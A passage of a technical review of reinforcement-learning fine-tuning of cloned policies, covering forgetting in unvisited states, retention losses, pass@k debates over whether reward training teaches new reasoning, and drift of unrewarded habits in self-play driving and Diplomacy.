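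In this case the policy was adapting sensibly to its training conditions, and the extra generators were wasteful only once the randomness stopped. Using smaller updates and removing the entropy bonus (a reward for varied actions) kept the clone's costs 3.6 percent above the optimum and made it more reliable at meeting demand. Removing the bonus alone left costs 8.8 percent above the optimum, so the size of the updates probably mattered too. Critic error may also have contributed, because the critic was trained on the rule's attempts, not the clone's.

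### Skills that fade in unvisited states

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) divides a task into near states, which the agent visits from the start of training, and far states, which it reaches only after learning to get through the near ones. In a video game, the near states might be the first level and the far states the later levels.

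A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so an update that improves behaviour on the first level can change behaviour on the fifth. Training can't correct that change through reward until the agent reaches the fifth level. If the policy were a table with separate entries for each state, the action probabilities for unvisited states would stay the same.

One of their toy examples is simple enough to work through. An agent has to walk right to fetch an apple and then left to carry it home. It observes only a number $o$, which is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back, and it steps right with probability

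$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wo+b)}} .$$

Suppose that $c=0.1$ and that pre-training on the way home left $w=0$ and $b=-3$, so the agent steps left 95 percent of the time whatever it observes. To make it step right 95 percent of the time on the way out, reward training has to raise $wo+b$ from −3 to about 3. Because the observation is small, gradient ascent does this almost entirely by raising $b$, which also applies on the way home. If the agent doesn't reach the apple in the meantime, it ends up stepping right about 95 percent of the time on the way home too. In the experiments, forgetting was worse when $c$ was smaller and when the apple was further away.

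Wołczyk and colleagues distinguish two situations in which this happens. In a *state coverage gap*, the agent, like the apple carrier, is good at the far states but never learned the near ones. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the agent learned both from a demonstrator, but small errors near the start usually stop it from reaching the far states. Any clone with serious compounding errors is at risk of this second gap.

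### NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a robot arm

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every game. Wołczyk and colleagues started from the best neural-network player available, a clone of a rule-based bot called AutoAscend. The clone had learned from 115 billion steps of the bot's play and scored 5,218 points on average, but it rarely left the first level. After plain reinforcement learning, its score fell to 647, below the 776 of a policy trained from scratch. An untrained critic probably doesn't explain the drop, because the team had first trained the critic for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen.

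To see what the agent had lost, the researchers started it from saved games at the points where AutoAscend had first reached level 4 and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle level. The skills needed there faded during plain reward training. Solving Sokoban earns no immediate points, but it gives access to equipment that is valuable later.

The other two experiments have state coverage gaps, and their agents had learned by reinforcement learning instead of cloning. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained on the rooms from Room 7 onwards and then had to play the game from the beginning. While it learned the early rooms, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. The rate started to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached that room again, but never regained its original level.

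In the third experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. It could already do the last two perfectly. With plain reward training, the arm learned the sequence no faster than it did when trained from scratch. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the wall task had fallen to zero, although the policy still gave high probability to some of the right actions. With a loss that protected the old skills, the arm completed all four tasks 80 percent of the time.

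Several variations on the robot experiment support the explanation. When the familiar tasks came first, the arm forgot nothing, and plain reward training did as well as the protected version or slightly better. When more unfamiliar tasks came first, plain reward training benefited less from pre-training. The benefit was scored on a scale where 0 means learning the wall task no faster than from scratch and 1 is the maximum. Plain reward training scored 0.18 with one unfamiliar task, though with a wide margin of error, and 0.00 with four. The protected version scored 0.93 and 0.97.

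A modest difference between the near and far states was enough to cause forgetting. In another variation, the unfamiliar tasks were copies of the familiar ones with a constant added to the arm's observations. The arm forgot nothing when the constant was 0.01, part of its skill when it was 0.1, and everything when it was 1.

### Retention losses

The protection consists of an extra loss that training minimises alongside the ordinary objective. Let $\pi_*$ be the pre-trained policy, with weights $\theta_*$, and $\pi_\theta$ the current one. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) penalises changes to the weights themselves:

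$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}}=\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{*,i})^2 .$$

The factor $F_i$ is large for weights on which the pre-trained policy's action probabilities depend strongly. A cloning loss penalises changes in behaviour on a set $B$ of saved states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

*Kickstarting* uses the same divergence, but on the states that the current policy visits:

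$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KS}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

Baker and colleagues used a KL penalty of this form, and their Minecraft agent stalled without it. For algorithms that learn from stored experience, Wołczyk and colleagues also tried *episodic memory*, which keeps some of the old experience in the store.

In NetHack, kickstarting doubled the clone's score:

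| NetHack policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clone | 5,218 |
| Clone after plain reward training | 647 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| With a cloning loss on saved states | 7,610 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 |

Kickstarting works here because the clone's behaviour is reasonable even in the near states, so penalizing the agent for departing from it does little harm. The penalty extends to new states as the agent gets deeper into the dungeon, but it doesn't prevent forgetting in states the agent has yet to reach, and the kickstarted agent struggled to keep its skill at Sokoban. The cloning loss used states from AutoAscend's games, which include Sokoban, so the agent kept training on the puzzle throughout.

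Kickstarting failed completely on the robot arm because the pre-trained policy had never learned to hammer, and the penalty kept the arm close to that policy's useless behaviour in front of the nail. The cloning loss applied only to saved states from the last two tasks, so the arm could still learn the first two. As few as 100 saved states preserved most of the benefit. Elastic weight consolidation needs no saved states during reward training and little extra computation, but it restricts changes to the weights even when they wouldn't damage an old skill. It beat plain reward training in all three environments but usually did worse than the best alternative.

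The NetHack scores don't fully isolate the effect of the losses. The team switched off the entropy bonus in the protected runs, and that bonus made a clone worse in the power-generator experiment. They also reduced the kickstarting penalty over time but kept the cloning loss at full strength, which may have limited the agent trained with the cloning loss. The robot experiments are better evidence that unvisited skills fade, because they have at least 20 training runs per result and include a comparison in which the familiar tasks come first.

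### Does reward training forget less than fine-tuning on examples?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot VLA with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. For each task they compared SFT with reward training, using dozens of settings of each. They rewarded only success and used no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on *other* tasks, testing the language model on general knowledge, reasoning and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

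At the same accuracy on the new task, reward training left the old abilities almost unchanged, while SFT damaged them. The best predictor of the damage was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the *new* task. It explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a small image-recognition experiment.

A small example shows why reward training tends to move a model less than SFT does. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, a correct answer in words with probability 0.3, and a correct answer in symbols with probability 0.1. If training keeps only the model's own correct answers, the probabilities become 0.75 for words and 0.25 for symbols, and the divergence from the original model is $\ln(1/0.4)=0.92$ nats. No other policy that is always correct is closer to the original. If the SFT examples all use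 symbols, the model learns to use symbols every time, and the divergence is $\ln(1/0.1)=2.30$ nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for policy gradients under simplifying assumptions. Their proof uses $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{original})$, while their best predictor of forgetting is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{trained})$, but the two predicted forgetting almost equally well in the image experiment.

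Reward training also differs from SFT in learning from wrong answers. On the science questions, they separated this from the use of the model's own answers:

| Training data | Model's own answers | Fixed answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | little forgetting | more forgetting (SFT) |
| Correct and incorrect answers | little forgetting (GRPO) | more forgetting |

The amount of forgetting depended on where the answers came from. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's outputs caused even less forgetting than reward training did.

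The NetHack and language-model findings are compatible. Shenfeld and colleagues show that reward training causes less forgetting than SFT, and Wołczyk and colleagues show that it can still cause a great deal. Their tasks also differ in structure. A language model can practise on any mathematics problem from the first batch, whereas the NetHack agent can't practise level 4 until it gets past level 1. The robot arm forgot nothing when it could practise its familiar tasks from the start. The language models also avoided the damage a critic can cause, because GRPO doesn't use one.

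Learning from the agent's own attempts favours small changes in the states the agent visits, but it supplies no data from the states it doesn't visit. A language model working as an agent on a long project also has far states, such as final testing of a program it hasn't yet managed to write. Shenfeld and colleagues' results don't cover that case, and Wołczyk and colleagues tested no model with more than a billion weights.

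In the image experiment, a measure of weight change similar to the EWC penalty explained only 58 percent of the variation in forgetting. That may be why EWC protected the NetHack agent less well than losses based on behaviour.

### When the old behaviour persists

Protection can also be too strong. In one small project, a team tried to teach an agent based on Baker and colleagues' Minecraft models to make an iron sword. They divided the task into five phases, each rewarding different materials, and used a KL penalty to keep the agent close to its policy from the previous phase. They varied the strength of the penalty, the learning rate and other settings over several orders of magnitude, but the agent either kept its old behaviour or deteriorated into random wandering, and it made no meaningful progress.

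The team suggests that the agent contained a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned process inside the network that pursues its own goals. On this view, cloning had given the agent the goal of imitating people, and this goal overrode the new rewards.

Too little practice is a simpler explanation. Each phase ran ten copies of the game for 10,000 ticks, or at most 83 minutes of play in total. All five phases come to about seven hours, compared with the 230,000 hours that Baker and colleagues used. The team also concedes that the agent was unlikely to stumble on the required behaviour by chance. Without rewarded attempts, a KL penalty keeps the agent close to its starting policy.

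The critic could have caused the wandering. The agent lost 0.1 points per tick and 50 points for dying, so it lost as many points by surviving for 25 seconds as by dying. Over 10,000 ticks, the time penalty alone adds up to −1,000. If the critic's estimates started near 0 or came from an earlier reward, they would have been far too high, and the updates would have made almost every action the agent took less likely, as in the example of the two runs. With a weak KL penalty or a high learning rate, that could easily destroy the clone's skills.

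An inherited goal explains why the agent clings to old behaviour but not why it wanders, since an agent with a goal strong enough to override the reward should keep pursuing that goal. This explanation also fits poorly with the project's success. The team retrained an agent that had learned to make diamond pickaxes, rewarding it for exploring and penalising it for injury and death. By their informal assessment, it learned to explore new areas and avoid hazards. The agent earned points for each new patch of ground, so it received rewards far more often than it could have for collecting the materials for a sword.

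A strong penalty or a lack of reward would make an agent keep repeating its old actions even without an inner goal. Better evidence for a goal would be flexible pursuit of it, such as finding a new way to the same result when the usual way is blocked. An easy first check would be to count how often the starting policy earned each phase's rewards before fine-tuning.

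## Does reward teach new behaviour or select among cloned behaviours?

One view is that reward training only selects among behaviours the cloned policy already produces occasionally, making the successful ones common. The other is that it can also teach behaviours the cloned policy would never have produced. If the first view is right, the cloned policy limits how well the final policy can perform, however long reward training continues.

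A language model gives every token some probability, so every finite answer has a positive probability under the clone, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*. Many correct answers are still so unlikely that nobody would see one in any feasible number of attempts. An experiment can therefore show only that a behaviour was too rare to find in the number of attempts made, not that the clone could never produce it.

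### Counting attempts

The usual measure is again pass@k. If each of the $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a clone has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 5 percent and its pass@64 is $1-0.95^{64}$, or about 96 percent. An agent that always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60 percent on both. The agent is twelve times as accurate on a single attempt, but the clone solves more problems when each gets 18 or more attempts.

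*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a criterion based on pass@k. If the trained policy's pass@k for large $k$ is close to or below the clone's, reward training has mainly moved probability among behaviours the clone already had. If the trained policy can solve problems that the clone could not solve in the same number of attempts, reward training has extended the range of problems the policy can solve.

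### Reasoning models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the main case for selection in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared reward-trained language models with their starting points on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The reward came from an automatic check of the answer, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most of the mathematics models had no supervised fine-tuning, so the clone in those cases is the pretrained model, which learned to predict human-written text.

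The trained models did better with one attempt, but the clones overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, a clone with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, kept falling.

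Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Such luck favours the clone, because its wrong answers vary more. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the clone had at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 hard questions it answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

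They also found that, on two AIME problems, the trained model's answers were about as predictable to the clone as its own more typical answers. This is direct evidence of selection, but from only two problems. By contrast, imitating a stronger model added something that reward training had not. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's worked reasoning stayed clearly above its starting point as $k$ grew.

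An average can hide problems gained and lost, so Wu and colleagues compared models question by question. They concentrated on ProRL, an NVIDIA project that trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on reward for unusually long. Its developers had concluded that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, and several of them also worked on the new comparison. With up to 16,384 attempts per question, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its clone failed and failed 175 that its clone solved. Two puzzles show how much depends on the number of attempts:

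| Puzzle | Attempts | Clone | ProRL (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

With 8,192 attempts on AIME 2024, the clone reached 93.3 percent and ProRL reached 83.3 percent. This comparison is weak evidence because a random guesser would almost certainly find every answer in that many attempts.

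The losses were much smaller in larger models. Two 14-billion-weight models each lost 23 of the about 2,500 questions that their clones could solve, and they gained 8 and 16 new ones.

Results from late 2026 are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reward training raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent, a drop equal to one problem in thirty. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that both measures rose for a small OLMo model on GSM8K, pass@1 from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They still interpret the result as selection, since the clone could already solve nearly every problem. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, which worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints. This suggests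 that the model's internal representation of a mistake hardly changed, but it doesn't explain the rise in pass@256.

### How variety disappears

Policy gradients favour the more common of two equally good answers. Suppose a clone gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Both correct answers have the same advantage, but the gradient multiplies it by each answer's current probability. In a policy with a separate score for each answer, the update therefore raises the first answer's score three times as much as the second's. At first both correct answers become more likely as the wrong ones become less likely. Once the wrong answers are nearly gone, the common answer keeps gaining probability while the rare one loses it.

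Small batches make this worse. In a group of eight attempts, the answer with probability 0.1 is missing 43 percent of the time, and the update can then reinforce only its rival. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, analyse a single update under simplifying assumptions. The answers in the batch always push up the total probability of correct answers. But if the batch earns a positive reward overall, the update lowers the scores of all answers outside it, including correct ones. With more attempts per problem, fewer correct answers are left out of the batch. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, some correct tokens lost probability when the batches were small, and none did when they were very large.

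Researchers often track this narrowing by measuring the policy's *entropy*, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$, which is zero when the policy always does the same thing. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which fits the example above. It also reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy.

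However, entropy is an imperfect measure of lost skills. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's average token entropy rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Some of that fall happened because wrong answers disappeared. Yue and colleagues made an RL-trained model's output more random until its entropy matched the clone's, and pass@k improved only slightly.

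Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. Further training on that problem can't usefully raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the policy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over the same problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent, so stopping after the fifth pass would have kept almost all of the pass@1 gain.

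Losing variety in a policy's answers matters most when a system can make several attempts and check them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) observes that retries add little on problems where the first answer is already right. Retries help on problems where the right answer turns up occasionally, and a policy that has lost variety may no longer produce it.

In AlphaGo, an early case, the network trained with reward through self-play won more than 80 percent of its games against the clone of human experts. But the full program also searched through possible continuations, and the clone was better at selecting which moves to examine. The developers suggested that this was because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, whereas reward training concentrates on the single best one. If a network puts nearly all its probability on one move, the search seldom examines the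 alternatives and is less likely to correct a mistake. The reward-trained network's games did, however, provide better training data for the network that estimated who would win.

### Narrowing a robot's actions on purpose

A robot usually needs only one reliable way to insert a part, so narrowing the policy's behaviour can be the goal. Sun and Song designed DICE-RL to do this. It freezes a diffusion clone and samples several action chunks from it. A small network adds a correction to each chunk, and the robot carries out the corrected chunk that a critic rates highest. Training penalises large corrections, but lifts the penalty where the critic rates the corrected action at least as highly as the original. It keeps the penalty if the rating is higher than the robot's past returns support, because the critic may be overestimating.

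On Tool Hang, a simulated assembly task, a policy cloned from 50 demonstrations succeeded 45 percent of the time. Fine-tuning it with DICE-RL raised this above 90 percent within about 2,000 practice attempts. The policy's actions became less varied mainly where their estimated value rose most, such as just before and during an insertion. Movements through open space, which need less precision, kept more of their variety. The trained policy also withstood random disturbances to its actions better than the clone, though Sun and Song don't claim that it copes better with unfamiliar situations.

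DICE-RL does more than select among cloned behaviours, because its corrections can produce actions that the clone would not. DSRL, which only chooses among the clone's own actions, learned more slowly in the same tests and performed worse at the end. The corrections therefore probably helped, although Sun and Song ran both methods themselves and had to adapt DSRL to work from camera images.

### Behaviour that the clone did not show

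ProRL provides some of the better evidence for new behaviour. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, its trained model kept outperforming the clone up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues report. But a clone that fails a problem $n$ times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about $3/n$ (at 95 percent confidence), which is 1.2 percent for 256 attempts and 0.02 percent for 16,384. The ProRL result therefore rules out that the clone already had these skills at a useful rate, but it could still have had them at a very low rate.

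Liu and colleagues continued training ProRL after its progress had stalled at 3,000 updates. When they raised the attempts per problem from 16 to 512, the average mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0, compared with 62.0 when they continued with 16. The plateau was therefore due at least partly to limited exploration. But these are first-attempt scores, and the paper's main comparisons don't test the original clone with many attempts, so the gain could come from further selection among cloned behaviours.

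Chen and colleagues looked for new skills directly. Their clone failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes of reward training, the model solved 70 of these at least once in another 256 attempts. Most of the 70 are weak evidence of new skills. If the success rate on a problem stayed at 1 in 256 throughout, there would be a 37 percent chance that the clone failed every attempt, and then a 63 percent chance of at least one success in the next 256. Only 3 of the 70 problems were solved five or more times, which would be hard to explain by luck for any single problem. By the end of training, 38 of the 265 problems counted as solved, but the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the clone could solve.

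In another experiment, they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so the updates could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 still rose above the clone's on two harder benchmarks. This shows that reward training doesn't have to reduce coverage. The result is weaker evidence of new skills, because a problem that the clone would solve 99 percent of the time with 256 attempts still produces eight failures in a row 87 percent of the time. Their full method, which gives most weight to such problems, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, a gain of three problems out of 30. On two larger benchmarks it roughly matched the clone.

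In *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), a VLA learned from 1,000 simulated demonstrations to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed the robot grasping the can, lifting it across and putting it down. After reward training, the robot pushed the can along the table instead, a shortcut the paper calls "pushcut". The reward depended only on success, so pushing the can into place received the same reward as lifting it there, and no KL penalty kept the policy close to the clone.

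The demonstrations clearly lacked the strategy of pushing the can into place, but the clone may already have had it. The clone succeeded in 28 percent of its attempts before reward training, and the paper doesn't report how often it nudged the can into place after a failed grasp. Practice also used a high sampling temperature, which makes unusual actions more frequent. The VLA had already learned from other data, which may have included pushing. Running the clone several thousand times at the same temperature and counting successful pushes would help settle the question. Similarly, the wiggle that Xu and colleagues' robot used to seat a plug was missing from the demonstrations, but that doesn't show that the clone never made it.

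In another *SimpleVLA-RL* experiment, reward training helped only when the VLA already had some skill at the tasks. A VLA given no demonstrations of the five tasks never succeeded, before or after reward training. Reward training raised average success from 7.3 to 25.4 percent with 100 demonstrations per task, and from 28.2 to 50.4 percent with 1,000.

### What counts as new

The choice of $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem, can determine whether reward training appears to have taught a new skill. If the clone solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 64 attempts will probably miss the skill and 4,096 will almost certainly find it. An experimenter who stops at 64 would report that reward training had taught something new. For a user who can make only one attempt, an increase in the success rate from 0.1 percent to 96 percent matters far more than whether the clone already had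 the skill.

Longer training can expand or shrink the range of problems a policy can solve. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, more passes through a fixed set of problems mostly reduced coverage. Wu and colleagues saw gains on two benchmarks turn into net losses by the end of a run. But a longer run gives an agent time to build on what it has just learned, if it keeps exploring.

Suppose a task has five stages and the clone completes each 10 percent of the time. It completes the whole task once in 100,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is about 0.3 percent. If each stage earns its own reward, training can select the successful actions at every stage until the agent nearly always finishes. Completing the task is then new behaviour in practice, even though the clone could already complete each stage some of the time. Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent, which earned rewards at steps along the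 way to a diamond pickaxe, probably improved partly in this way.

Reinforcement learning can create new behaviour without starting from a cloned policy, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, so the limits measured here come from particular ways of exploring and training. In the language-model comparisons, most of the measured improvement comes from selecting among cloned behaviours, and the trained models solve few problems that the original models could not. Those comparisons cover models with at most 32 billion weights, mostly on short problems with checkable answers. The results may not hold for much larger models that are trained for longer and act over many steps.

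## What happens to demonstrated habits that the reward does not mention?

*Drift* is movement away from demonstrated habits that the reward does not score. The robot that learned to push a can towards a pot had drifted, because every demonstration showed a lift but pushing lost it no reward. Drift differs from forgetting, in which the agent loses a skill that would have earned reward. Forgetting lowers the score once the agent reaches states where it needs the skill, so further practice can repair it. Further practice gives the agent no reason to reverse drift, because drift does not affect the score.

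If a gentle lift and a tug earn the laundry robot the same return, the exact policy gradient creates no pressure to replace lifts with tugs. While worse actions remain, it even favours the more common of the two. This helps an established habit persist, but nothing restores the habit if something else changes it.

Noise in the updates can change a habit that the reward does not mention. If a few tugs happen to occur in attempts that succeed for other reasons, the update makes tugging more likely. The network also uses the same weights in every state, so learning to handle a sleeve can change how the robot lifts. Suppose the robot lifts gently with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and otherwise tugs, with $p$ starting at 95 percent ($z=2.94$). If each update shifts $z$ by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total shift after 3,600 updates has a standard deviation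 of $0.05\times\sqrt{3600}=3$. By then, the robot tugs more often than it lifts gently in about one run in six.

A small advantage does more damage because its effects add up in the same direction. If tugging saves a moment and this lowers $z$ by only 0.001 per update, 3,600 updates lower it by 3.6, and gentle lifts fall to 34 percent. The laundry reward has no term for gentleness, but its penalty for every step gives faster lifts this kind of advantage.

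Losing these habits may cause problems only later, as with the furniture-assembling policy, whose jerky movements did little harm in simulation but never worked on the real arm.

### Learning to drive with copies of oneself

Many habits are conventions, which work only because other people share them. Conventions are at particular risk in *self-play*, where an agent trains with copies of itself and every change in its behaviour also changes how its partners behave.

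Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each can keep to its own right or its own left. If they choose the same side, they pass and each earns 1. Otherwise they block each other and earn 0. When a policy that keeps right with probability $p$ plays against a copy of itself, it earns $p$ on average by going right and $1-p$ by going left. Going right is better by $2p-1$, so training pushes $p$ towards 1 if it starts above one half and towards 0 if it starts below.

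| Policy | Average reward with a copy | Average reward with people who keep right |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clone that keeps right 95% of the time | 0.905 | 0.95 |
| Always keeps right | 1 | 1 |
| Always keeps left | 1 | 0 |

An agent that starts near one half is equally likely to end up on either side. Both outcomes earn a perfect score in training, and the difference shows only when the agent interacts with people.

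The clone does well here because, at $p=0.95$, going right is better by 0.9, so self-play strengthens the human convention. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes earlier work by Lerer and Peysakhovich as adding human data to self-play to enlarge the "basin of attraction". This is the set of starting points from which training arrives at the existing convention. Starting from a model trained on such data can only make that outcome more likely.

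But a convention covers many situations, and the clone may be weak in some of them. Where demonstrations are scarce and the clone keeps right only 45 percent of the time, the same training moves it to the left. Starting from a clone also gives little protection to habits that can change gradually. To switch sides, an agent has to pass through a stage in which it often blocks its own copy, but it can shorten its following distance by a few centimetres at a time, and each reduction may slightly increase its reward. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) points out that agents trained with copies of themselves may drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times would allow.

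They trained simulated cars in self-play with and without a penalty for departing from a clone of 30 minutes of human driving. They then tested each policy among its own copies and among replays of recorded human traffic, in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes:

| Policy | Collisions with copies | Collisions with replayed traffic | Reached goal in replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
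| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

The plain self-play policy collided three times as often in human traffic as among its copies. Some of that increase comes from the test, because replayed cars follow their recorded paths and cannot brake to avoid a collision. But the penalised policy faced the same traffic and collided about half as often as the plain one. It collided no less often than the clone but reached its goal much more often.

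### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at once. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including a rival's. In the no-press version the players cannot talk, so they also use support orders to signal that they want an alliance, and an agent that misreads these signals makes enemies.

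Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, compared several ways of using human games. DORA, an earlier agent, learned by self-play from random weights. DNVI was trained similarly, but its policy network, which proposes moves, and its value network, which evaluates positions, were first trained on human games. Nothing in the self-play training then kept DNVI close to human play. In a variant called DNVI-NPU, the policy network stayed fixed during self-play and only the value network learned.

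Their own agent, Diplodocus, relies on a method called piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Before each turn, the program searches for good policies for all the players, and each player $i$ maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward given the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$, $\tau_i$ is a frozen clone of human play, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

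A policy can stay close to a clone and still play better than it does. Jacob and colleagues found that a search anchored to a clone of strong amateur chess players predicted those players' moves slightly better than the clone alone, raising accuracy from 53.2 to 54.3 percent. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. With some settings, the search won more than 90 percent of its games against the clone and still predicted human moves better. People also plan ahead, so adding a little planning can make a clone's play more like theirs.

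Diplodocus uses a range of values for $\lambda$. During training, each simulated player draws a value at random, so some players stay close to human play while others mostly pursue reward. In a real game, Diplodocus models the other players as varying in the same way, but uses a very low $\lambda$ for its own play so that it plays mainly to win.

Bakhtin and colleagues placed each agent in a population of existing programs for 1,000 games. The players' scores in each game add up to 100 percent, so seven equal players would average 14.3 percent. The standard errors here are all about one percentage point:

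| Agent | Use of human games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | none | 13% |
| HedgeBot | search with cloned networks, no reward training | 14% |
| DNVI | cloned start | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | cloned start, with the clone proposing moves during self-play | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty, stronger in training | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | KL penalty, weaker for some players in training | 29% |

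Agents that started from the clone scored about two points more than agents with a random start, which is barely more than the margin of error. DNVI scored one point more than HedgeBot, which had no reward training. Adding a KL penalty toward the clone during self-play helped considerably, and agents trained this way scored almost twice as much as DNVI.

The population may have favoured Diplodocus. Five of the eight programs in it used the same kind of penalised search, and one of those had gone through similar reward training. But Bakhtin and colleagues also tested the agents against six copies of HedgeBot, giving every agent the same search procedure, and DNVI and DORA again did far worse.

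The researchers measured drift by checking how often each policy's most probable move matched the human's in about 630 games held back from the clone's training. DNVI started as a copy of human play, but its predictions of human moves became less accurate as self-play went on. Diplodocus-High's accuracy stayed high while its results improved.

In a 200-game tournament, 62 people played against four agents, with one agent and six people in each game. The players knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 games:

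| Agent | Average score, with standard error | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. The tournament results do not distinguish BRBot, which learned to play against six copies of the human clone, from either version of Diplodocus. They also do not show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, since the person ranked second averaged 25 percent, with a standard error of 6 points. The ranks use Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition and the starting position.

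DNVI did not play in the tournament, so the evidence against a cloned start alone comes from the games between programs. The tournament does show how badly an agent can do among people when its habits differ from theirs. Three expert players examined games without knowing which agent had played them. One thought that DORA misjudged what people were likely to do, and cited a game in which it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, though one also called Diplodocus-Low very weak.

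DORA's method had earlier learned to play a two-player version of Diplomacy at superhuman strength without human data. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy at equilibrium does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, even if its play looks strange to humans. AlphaGo Zero could ignore human habits for the same reason. This guarantee does not hold with seven players who need allies. Bakhtin and colleagues report that two equally well-trained agents can each look very weak among copies of the other, just as a car that keeps left fails among cars that keep right.

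### Half an hour of human driving

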